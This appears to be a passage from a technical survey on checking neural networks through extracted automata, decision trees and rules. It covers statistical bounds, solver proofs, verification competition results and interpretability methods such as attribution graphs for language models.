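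| Method | Specifications with a fault found | Average time | Average queries to the network | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |
| Extraction, then model checking | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |

Random testing of the network found the most faults. Extracting a complete automaton and then checking it took the longest and found about a quarter as many. The final automata from this method averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, which only had to learn enough to decide whether the property held.

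The property-directed method was over four times as fast as random testing and used a tenth of the queries, but it missed faults in at least 13 specifications. Its counterexamples were also a tenth as long, which makes them easier to diagnose, and the automaton often revealed a pattern. For the counterexample $abcee$, the sequence $abce$ formed a loop in the extracted automaton, and the network made the same mistake after any number of repetitions of $abce$ from 1 to 100. Khmelnitsky and colleagues automated this search and found such families of related counterexamples for 81 of the 109 faults. A list of failed random tests would not show that the failures share a cause.

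The method comes with a theorem that any counterexample it reports is a real fault, because the program has run the network on that sequence. If the method reports that the network satisfies the specification, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the network violates the specification on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random sequences. The proof is a one-sided form of the transfer bound. The automaton accepts nothing that the specification forbids, so it rejects any forbidden sequence that the network accepts, and the random test bounds how common such disagreements are.

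The theorem depends on the size of the random test. The usual formula, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error in the estimated rate and $\gamma$ the chance of exceeding it. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* prints the formula with $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ apparently interchanged. The 2022 version has the standard form in its algorithm but keeps the interchanged one in a proof. The experiments are unaffected, because both values were 0.0005. But someone who used the interchanged formula to support a rate of 1 in 10 million with 95% confidence would run about 3,400 tests, which support a rate of only about 1 in 1,100.

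When the test finds no violations, the standard formula gives a larger sample size than necessary because it allows for any observed violation rate. With $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.0005, it gives 16.6 million sequences, while the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule gives $\ln(1/\gamma)/\varepsilon$, or about 15,200. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used a formula of the second kind for the extraction and property-directed methods, with an allowance for repeated rounds.

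They also varied how the property-directed method chose its random sequences, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. Drawing symbols at random found 94 faults, and sampling with the help of the current automaton found 109. Searching for sequences on which the network's output was uncertain found only 30. The networks and specifications were the same each time, so a report of no faults depends heavily on which sequences the program tried. The theorem's percentage also applies to the distribution that supplied the sequences, and random strings of symbols may be quite unlike the inputs a network receives in service.

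### Sequences of numbers, and transformers

L* needs a short, fixed list of symbols, whereas sensors produce numbers. A developer can sort the numbers into bins, but the automaton then can't detect a rise between consecutive readings in the same bin. Register automata solve this by storing a few values from the sequence and comparing later values with them. An automaton with one register can check that a hazard reading rises at every step.

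Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, extract register automata from networks by querying them. They tested the method on LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and on transformers, the design behind current language models. The networks they tested classify sequences and do not generate text. They also cite a 2025 method by Adriaensen and Maene that extracts Moore machines (finite automata with an output attached to each state) from transformers.

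The program checks robustness, meaning that no small change to a sequence changes its classification. It proposes an automaton and compares it with the network on fresh samples. When the two agree on a sample, the program searches for a nearby sequence that the automaton classifies differently, and runs the network on it. If the network's classification changes too, the sequence is a genuine counterexample to the network's robustness. Otherwise, the program uses the sequence to help correct the automaton.

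Hong and colleagues ran this on 19 tasks, with two networks per task and five ways of measuring how far apart two sequences are.

| Outcome | Runs out of 190 |
|---|---|
| Genuine counterexample on the network | 142 |
| Automaton accepted as robust | 38 |
| No result after ten rounds | 10 |

Among the runs that reached a result, 36 needed more than one round, and these produced 1,837 sequences that changed the automaton's answer but not the network's. Faults found in the surrogate were therefore often absent from the network, so it was essential to run the network on each suspect sequence. The search also tested a measure of distance that treats two sequences as close if one is a stretched version of the other. All 38 networks failed under that measure, and in 36 cases the counterexample had a different length from the original. Many existing checkers would miss these counterexamples because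 they fix the input length.

The 38 accepted automata are much weaker evidence about the networks. Each test used 600 samples and allowed up to 30 disagreements, which supports an agreement rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. By the transfer bound, a network could therefore violate a property of its automaton on up to 10% of inputs. In the tests, the accepted automata agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of samples, with a median of 99.6%. But the 95% confidence applies to one round of testing, and the program could run ten. Over ten rounds, the confidence drops to 50% unless each round uses about 460 more samples, a correction that Hong and colleagues describe.

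The robustness guarantee covers only the automaton. The network agrees with the automaton at the sampled sequence, but it may still change its answer at a neighbouring sequence where the automaton's answer stays the same.

### Surrogates with a known error rate

In *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026), the property is that the network's answer is correct. The transfer bound then caps the network's error rate at the surrogate's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. A developer needs labelled examples to establish the surrogate's error rate, but can use cheaper, unlabelled ones to compare it with the network. The unlabelled examples must come from the same distribution and must not be in the training data.

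Bazinet and colleagues chose surrogates for which statistical theory gives tight upper bounds on the error rate. One kind is a network trained on a small random subset of the data, so that the remaining labelled examples serve as a test set. Another is a network with so few trainable parameters that it has little capacity to memorise examples. Every bound in the table holds with 99% confidence.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR10) |
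|---|---|---|
| Network's measured error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Limit through the random-subset surrogate | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Limit through the compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Earlier method based on dividing up the inputs | 86.55% | 90.58% |

Random guessing among the ten classes gives an error of 90%, so the earlier method established almost nothing about these networks. The new limits are informative, though still about three to seven times the measured error. For the compressed surrogate on photographs, the surrogate's own limit was 20.15%, and its disagreement with the network added 15 percentage points.

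Labelled test data would give a better limit where they exist. The digits come with 10,000 labelled test images, and an error of 0.50% on those gives a direct limit of about 0.7%. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that a good surrogate for a very complex model can be hard to find. Their surrogates are also neural networks that nobody can read, so the experiments support the transfer method but don't show that a readable set of rules would agree with the network closely enough.

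Another of their experiments addresses the gap, noted earlier, between the network a developer examined and the version that goes into service. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to make it faster. Bazinet and colleagues compared two language models that classify product reviews with compressed versions of themselves. For versions using four bits per weight, the upper limit on disagreement with the original was about 2%. A developer could therefore put a limit on the compressed version's error rate by adding about two percentage points to the rate measured on the original. That margin may be acceptable for product reviews, but it is far too large to support a claim about events that happen once in 10 million inputs.

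### Surrogates that predict a margin

Some properties have a margin, such as how much farther a vehicle stayed from an obstacle than required. A positive margin means the vehicle met the requirement. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) simulate a whole system under different conditions and fit a surrogate that predicts the margin from the conditions. They use conformal prediction, the method described earlier for single inputs, to find a distance $d$ such that the true margin lies within $d$ of the prediction with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

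Suppose $d$ is 0.5 metres and the surrogate predicts a margin of at least 0.8 metres under all conditions in some range. The system can then break the requirement only if the prediction is wrong by more than $d$, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the interval around the prediction is entirely negative, the range is unsafe. If it includes zero, the result is unknown, and the program splits the range and fits a new surrogate to each part, because surrogates are usually more accurate over smaller ranges.

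In the earlier bounds for yes-or-no outputs, a poor surrogate raises the limit on the violation rate. Here it widens the interval while the probability stays at $1-\varepsilon$, so more results are unknown. The guarantee still depends on the distribution of conditions that the user supplies.

Fan and colleagues write that their method can potentially provide the needed level of guarantee with any number of samples. In the standard conformal procedure this is only technically true, because with too few samples the interval is infinitely wide. For a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, a finite interval requires at least $1/\varepsilon - 1$ simulations that were not used to fit the surrogate. If the failure rate is 1 in 10 million, that is about 10 million simulations.

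## Proving rules on the network itself, or deploying the rules instead

Sampling can't show that a network never breaks a rule. A developer has two other options, neither of which depends on how often the rules and the network agree. The developer can treat the extracted rule as a guess and use a program called a solver to prove or refute it on the network, or can replace the network with the rules.

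### Checking a rule with a solver

A solver searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints, and can also prove that none exist. To check a rule, the developer enters the network's calculations, the rule's condition and the negation of its conclusion as constraints. Any solution is a counterexample to the rule. If there is no solution, the rule holds for every input, including those never tested.

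Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the outputs of the braking network's two hidden units. Each unit becomes a choice between two sets of linear constraints:

$$(x_i \ge 1 \text{ and } h_i = x_i - 1) \quad\text{or}\quad (x_i \le 1 \text{ and } h_i = 0).$$

To check the rule "brake if $x_1$ is above 2", the solver looks for readings with $x_1 > 2$ and $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$. The first unit must be on, so $h_1$ is above 1. Since $h_2$ is never negative, the sum is also above 1, which contradicts the second constraint. No solution exists, so the rule is proved.

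The simple tree also satisfies the rule "do not brake if both readings are at most 2". To check this rule on the network, the solver searches for an input with $x_1 \le 2$, $x_2 \le 2$ and $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. If only one unit is on, the sum $h_1 + h_2$ can't exceed 1. If both are on, the sum exceeds 1 when the readings add up to more than 3, as 1.8 and 1.8 do. The network brakes on that input, so the rule is false for the network. The developer might then try a cut-off of 1.5 for both readings. Each unit now outputs at most 0.5, so the sum is at most 1 and the weaker rule holds.

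One of the tree's two rules is true of the network and the other is false, but a reader couldn't tell this from the tree's agreement with the network on 94.4% of inputs. Once the true rule has been proved, it no longer matters how the developer found it.

### Three questions about a rule set

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard such checks are. A rule has the form "if the input meets condition $\varphi$, the output meets condition $\psi$". The conditions may compare single inputs or weighted sums with numbers, or require at least $m$ of $n$ conditions to hold. Wurm also covers monotonicity rules, such as "a higher reading never lowers the score". These rules compare two inputs, so the transfer bound does not apply to them directly. Wurm handles them by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating the pair as one larger network.

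Wurm considers three questions:

- Do the rules hold for the given network?
- Are they consistent, meaning that at least one network could obey them all?
- Are they exhaustive, meaning that they leave at most one possible output for each input?

A rule set can be complete and free of contradictions and still describe the network incorrectly. The braking tree amounts to two rules: brake if either reading is above 2, and otherwise don't. These rules cover every case and never conflict, but the network sometimes brakes when neither reading is above 2. An assessor who checks only for completeness and contradictions therefore learns nothing about the network.

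Wurm also proves a limit on what rules of the first three kinds can express. If a finite set of them is consistent and exhaustive, only a network whose output never changes can obey it. For any other network, there is a small box of inputs in which the output varies and each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. Rearranging which input in the box gets which output breaks no rule, because the rules already allowed every one of those outputs there. The rules therefore permit a second network. This limit applies to numerical outputs, such as the braking network's score. Rules can still fix a yes-or-no decision, as the three exact braking rules do. The limit also does not apply to exact conversion to a tree, because a branch can end in a formula that relates the output to the inputs, such as $x_1 + x_2 - 2$.

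### Why checking is hard in the worst case

Wurm proves that checking whether rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Being in co-NP means that when a rule is false, there is short evidence of this that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a list of which units are on, since the remaining constraints are then linear and easy to solve. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most researchers believe that none exists.

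The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every one of a list of clauses, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Let $f$ clip a number to between 0 and 1, which a few ReLU units can do. The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and computes

$$v_i = f(2x_i - 1), \qquad \bar v_i = f(1 - 2x_i).$$

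These stand for "variable $i$ is true" and "variable $i$ is false", and at most one of them is above zero. For each clause, the network adds up the three matching values and clips the result to get $c_j$. With $q$ clauses, the output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c_1 + \dots + c_q - (q - 1)),$$

which reaches 1 only if every clause reaches 1. Now consider the rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". It holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could check every rule quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

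Unless the common belief is wrong, this result rules out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular braking or ventilator network may still be easy to check. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* makes the same point about hard optimisation problems in general. It reports that leading solvers for one common type of problem are a thousand to a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

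Solvers for networks save most of their time by calculating bounds. They use the ranges of the inputs to work out the highest and lowest value each unit can take. These bounds alone prove the braking rule if both readings are at most 1.5. If both can be as high as 2, the bounds allow a sum of up to 2, so the solver has to split the problem, for instance into cases where a unit is on and cases where it is off. Solvers can handle a large network if most of its units never need splitting.

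### What solvers could check in 2026

An annual competition tests what these methods can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Four of them solved every problem in a set of 100 logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables and were turned into networks much as in Wurm's proof.

| Networks | Weights and constants | Inputs | What each question covered | Settled by the best tool |
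|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of sensor readings | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| Artificial "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | a whole square of inputs | 32 of 32 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | slight changes to one photograph | 160 of 200 |
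| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | slight changes to one photograph | 18 of 18 |

The largest network had 138 million weights, but each question about it covered only one photograph and slight changes to some or all of its pixels. An extracted rule usually covers a large part of the input space, and solvers settled questions that broad only for networks with few inputs. The most realistic of these are the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each and advise unmanned aircraft how to turn. Early checks of 186 questions about them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question.

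Small transformers were harder to verify than results on the much larger VGG-16 network would suggest. The competition used two image transformers with about 70,000 weights each, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 123 of 200 questions about them. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200. However, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the questions, had left out most of those with a known counterexample, so the set was unlikely to expose false proofs.

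Solvers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, ACT gave ten, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but they usually have to take an answer of "holds" on trust. Ladner and colleagues list having solvers output checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, a developer could at least run two independently written solvers on each rule.

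The network's actual behavior can also differ slightly from what was proved, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that answers very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. A rule with some margin avoids most of this problem.

### Finding rules that a solver can prove

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) had already extracted rules and proved them with a solver called Reluplex when Wurm wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules. Under their rules, the network gives a particular answer if certain hidden units are on and certain others are off. In the braking network, only one such pattern settles the decision without further conditions. If both units are off, the network doesn't brake.

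They find such patterns in two ways. The first method starts from a single input, records which units are on, and drops conditions as long as the solver can still prove the answer. The second method records the on-off states of one layer for many inputs and fits a decision tree that predicts the answer from them. Each branch is a candidate rule. When the solver finds a counterexample, the program adds conditions to the rule and tries again.

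On one ACAS Xu network, the second method found 25 patterns in under five minutes. One of them, for the answer "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of the 384,221 known inputs. Reluplex could prove a version of this pattern only after two rounds of added conditions, and that version fixed the state of 48 of the layer's 50 units. The proof took less than five minutes, but a person learns little from a list of 48 units.

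Gopinath and colleagues translated patterns into readable ranges for the aircraft's sensor readings, such as distance, angle and speed. Experts on the system confirmed that some of these rules were valid and new to them. Some of the ranges came from patterns that Reluplex hadn't managed to prove in 12 hours, so the list mixes proved rules with likely ones. One published rule requires an angle of at least −0.314 and at most −3.14, which no number satisfies. This is presumably a misprint, but a solver would report the rule as proved because no input can break it. A safety case should therefore show that a proved rule's condition occurs in service.

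The patterns also helped to prove rules that engineers had written. To prove that condition $A$ leads to output $B$, one can prove that $A$ always produces a certain pattern and that the pattern always produces $B$. This cut one proof from 31 minutes to 7. A direct proof of another rule timed out after 12 hours, but when it was split into many parallel checks, the longest took 2 hours and 10 minutes. The patterns don't have to be readable for this purpose, because only the solver uses them.

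The method now exists as a tool. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) lists the tool's uses, which include proof, monitoring a network in service and repairing it.

### Features without a formula

A solver can only check properties that someone can write as constraints. "Both readings are at most 2" is easy to write this way, but nobody has a formula for "there is a pedestrian in the picture". Feature-Guided Analysis looks for rules about features like the pedestrian. People label images by whether a feature is present, and a decision tree is fitted to predict the label from the outputs of the network's hidden units. The method keeps only the branches that are correct on every training image.

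In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on new networks. They couldn't reuse the originals because one dataset belonged to Boeing and neither the code nor the other network was public. Precision here is the share of images meeting a rule's condition that also show the feature. Recall is the share of images with the feature that also meet the condition.

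| Task | Features | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway centre line (original study) | 12 | 76.7% | 61.9% |
| Road scenes (original study) | 8 | 74.3% | 32.1% |
| Handwritten digits (replication) | 14 | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| Types of lymphoma (replication) | 6 | 99.4% | 46.1% |

All of these rules were perfect on the training images. On test images, the original study's rule for "no skid marks" was never right, and its rule for an aircraft positioned on the centre line was right 13.5% of the time. A rule's being right on every known example was weak evidence that it would be right on new ones, especially in a dataset of 450 images.

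The replication's precision is much higher, but its features were easier because they were the digits and lymphoma types, or groups of them, that the networks had been trained to tell apart. For lymphoma, Formica and colleagues also kept only image patches that a network had classified with a score above 95%. The original studies used features such as shadows and parked vehicles, which a network may represent less clearly or not at all. The replication therefore supports the method for classes that a network already separates well, but doesn't show how well it works on the features a safety engineer would want to check. Even at 99.6%, a rule is wrong about once in 270 times, and without a formula to prove, the developer has to rely on measurement again.

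### Proofs about rules that may not match the network

In *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, Beyene and Sahu (2022) propose constrained Horn clauses as a language for safety evidence. These are "if... then" statements in which some conditions are unknown, and a solver has to find conditions that make all the statements true. Software engineers already use them to verify ordinary programs. Beyene and Sahu would extract rules from a network with an existing tool, translate them into clauses and give them to an existing solver. The clauses would then serve both as input to a proof and as a document in the safety case.

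Beyene and Sahu tried this on a simulated car that steers by camera. The extraction produced between 1,382 and 12,414 rules per driving scenario, each with 14 to 21 conditions on average, and the solver took between 2 and 43 minutes. The solver returned "sat" for two scenarios and "unsat" for two, but they do not explain which result means safe. In most work with Horn clauses, "sat" means that the property holds. On that reading, the car was safe in traffic but not when driving straight ahead.

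The larger problem is that the solver worked only on the rules, not the network. The network takes a camera image as input, while the rules use only positions, speeds and directions, and Beyene and Sahu report no check that the two agree. The proof is sound for the rules, but without a measured disagreement rate it puts no limit on what the network might do.

A shared formal language lets a reviewer find mistakes in the safety requirement itself. As printed, the requirement counts a situation as safe if the angle between the two vehicles' paths is at least 60 degrees and the other vehicle is not both close and at an angle of 15 degrees or less. The second condition adds nothing, since an angle of 60 degrees or more is never 15 or less. Distance therefore has no effect, and a vehicle far away at 30 degrees counts as a danger, but a solver would still accept the requirement.

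### Running the tree instead

If the rules control the vehicle, a proof about the rules also applies to the deployed system. Gopinath and colleagues tested a partial version of this approach on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. When the units of an early layer matched a rule, the system returned the rule's answer and skipped the remaining layers, so it followed those rules automatically. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

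The best-known method for replacing a whole network is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It applies to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, or state. The resulting way of choosing actions is called a policy. Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier, because one wrong action can lead to states that the network never visits and the training data don't cover. VIPER deals with this by letting the tree make its own mistakes:

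1. Run the current policy (the network at first, and later the latest tree) and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data.
3. Resample the data so that states where a wrong action would be costly appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree and return to step 1. At the end, keep the best tree.

The weight in step 3 is

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

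where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward if it takes action $a$ first and then carries on as usual. If every action is about equally good, the weight is near zero. If one wrong move loses the game, the weight is large.

Bastani and colleagues use a constructed game to show that the rate of agreement with the network is a bad guide to a policy's performance. In the game, a policy that rarely differs from the network earns nothing because it goes wrong at the decisive moment, while one that differs far more often earns almost the full reward. Choosing by agreement rate would select the first policy. Their theorem on how closely the copy's performance matches the network's doesn't cover decision trees, for which VIPER uses a rule of thumb. The safety argument doesn't need the theorem, though, because the proofs concern the finished tree.

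VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores on three tasks, as the networks did. What Bastani and colleagues could prove depended on the task:

- In a toy version of the video game Pong, with one paddle and a wall, the tree never loses. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. The solver first found a case where the tree missed the ball, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer.
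- In the cart-pole task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. They give a method for proving that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. They also calculated a region from which the system settles back to its goal, using a more accurate approximation.
- In Atari's Pong, they checked only robustness to small changes in the input, because they had no equations for how the game behaves.

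So there is no longer a gap between the surrogate and the network, but there is still one between the equations and the real world. A proof about a network controller would have the same gap, since it also needs a model of the system the controller acts on.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) instead uses similar trees to support safety claims about the original networks. It extracts trees from networks that coordinate groups of robots and proves safety properties of the trees, which match the networks 97.9% of the time. The evidence that these properties carry over to the networks comes from random simulations, in which the results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. The proofs would apply directly if the robots ran the trees, but if they run the networks, the evidence is only as strong as the simulations. A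 difference of 0.6 percentage points would be large for a collision rate.

Developers also have less reason than in 2018 to replace a network with rules they can verify. That year, Bastani and colleagues described verifying networks as very inefficient or even infeasible. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers methods that prove collision avoidance and other properties on the trained network itself. For a controller as small as ACAS Xu, a developer may be able to prove such properties without replacing the network.

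### Is a readable model good enough?

A tree that a solver can check may still be too large for a person to check. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can work through a deep VIPER tree's calculations by hand. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the trees are also larger than they need to be for their performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, prune extracted policies for this reason. Pruning can change what a tree does, so any earlier proof has to be repeated on the pruned version.

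Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that is wrong in places can mislead people about the model, whereas people can read an interpretable model directly. Interpretable models also make mistakes, but people can find those mistakes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* quotes Rudin and colleagues as saying that "understandable models have understandable flaws".

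One objection to deploying the rules is that readable models perform worse, and lower accuracy can itself be a safety problem. On the ventilator task, the decision tree did clearly worse than the network, so a hospital that switched to the tree would get clearer reasons for its predictions, but more of them would be wrong.

Rudin's side can answer with what statisticians call the Rashomon effect. For many tasks, a large number of different models are about equally accurate. Some of them may be simple, and a developer could then use one with little or no loss of accuracy. The survey adds that the usual ways of growing trees are shortcuts that can miss the best tree, and that solvers can now search for it directly. The tree in the ventilator comparison may therefore have lost more than the best tree would. But the Rashomon effect doesn't guarantee an accurate simple model for every task. A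 developer can find out only by making a serious attempt to train one, and a developer who keeps the network should be able to show the results of that attempt.

Rules are harder to interpret when the input is an image. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.4" is explicit but meaningless to a reader. Bastani and colleagues avoided this by giving their Pong tree the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need such a description anyway. But a real vehicle has to convert camera images into positions, usually with another neural network. The braking decision can then be a short list of rules with a proof, but the proof doesn't help if the vision network fails to detect a pedestrian.

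## Simplified stand-ins for parts of large language models

The extraction methods described so far do not work on large language models. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token inputs, so a method that queries the model can sample almost none of them. Methods that use the weights or hidden units have so far worked only on far smaller networks. The models' design is another obstacle. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that finite automata, which suit recurrent networks, can't capture everything a transformer's attention layers can compute.

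Researchers therefore describe only parts of the model. They look for the components behind one behaviour, train a simpler component to replace some layers, or write rules for a single component. The vote among table rows that Biloš and colleagues proposed for tabular foundation models is one such description.

In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers that every layer adds to. A layer usually has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. The MLP is a network with one hidden layer, like the braking network but far larger.

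### Circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of finding circuits. Most rely on activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's output with the output it had on another prompt, and measures how much the answer changes. The ACDC algorithm patches the connections between components, working backwards from the output, and removes each one whose replacement changes the result by less than a chosen threshold.

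One well-understood circuit continues repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", a two-layer transformer with only attention heads predicts "C". A head in the first layer writes each token's identity into the position after it, so the position of "C" holds a record that "B" came before it. A head in the second layer attends to a position whose record matches the current token, "B", and copies the token at that position.

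A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour continues with everything else disabled. In the braking network, when both readings are 1.8, both hidden units are necessary and neither is sufficient, because each outputs only 0.8. When both readings are 2.5, either unit alone is sufficient and neither is necessary. Switching units off distinguishes these two cases, but the SHAP scores do not, because each reading scored one half in both.

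Circuits in language models are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and components outside it may handle edge cases. Many safety claims are about those edge cases.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

The components of a circuit, such as a whole MLP, can be as hard to understand as the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, replaced all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a trained stand-in made of millions of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. If $x^\ell$ is the model's internal state for a token at layer $\ell$, the active features $a^\ell$ and the stand-in's version $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP's output are

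$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real MLP output $y^\ell$, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

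Ameisen and colleagues built transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%.

When the transcoder replaced its MLPs, the research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Chance agreement is close to zero because there are so many possible tokens, and the team had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. Still, a stand-in that chooses a different token on half of such prompts can't represent the model in a safety argument.

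To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds an error term for each layer and token, $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, which is the part of the MLP's output that the features do not reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the features describe the model correctly or that the stand-in would match the model on other prompts.

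The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight between them. For example, the research model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying their initials, which lead to features for saying "DAG". A full graph is too large to read, so the team prunes it. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained.

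The graph also includes error terms, as nodes that influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on them. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back through features to the prompt rather than to an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from sources other than error terms. On one representative prompt, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. Neither score measures fidelity, because both are calculated inside the corrected stand-in, which always agrees with the model on the prompt it was built for.

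Error terms can make up most of the graph when the input is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had picked the option marked as correct, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct.

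### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder that reproduced every MLP output in its training data might compute those outputs differently from the MLP. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model by changing a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs and checking whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

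For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the team reversed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly separated the path for the last digit from those for the approximate size, but it did not predict the exact result.

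Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. When the team made the same change in the stand-in and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders reproduced the model's outputs better but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size, so choosing the transcoder that best matches the outputs could mean choosing a less faithful one.

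The tests on individual graphs were also fairly lenient. The team usually changed several features at once, kept attention fixed, and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. A successful test shows that those features can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they normally affect it.

### Replacement models in 2026

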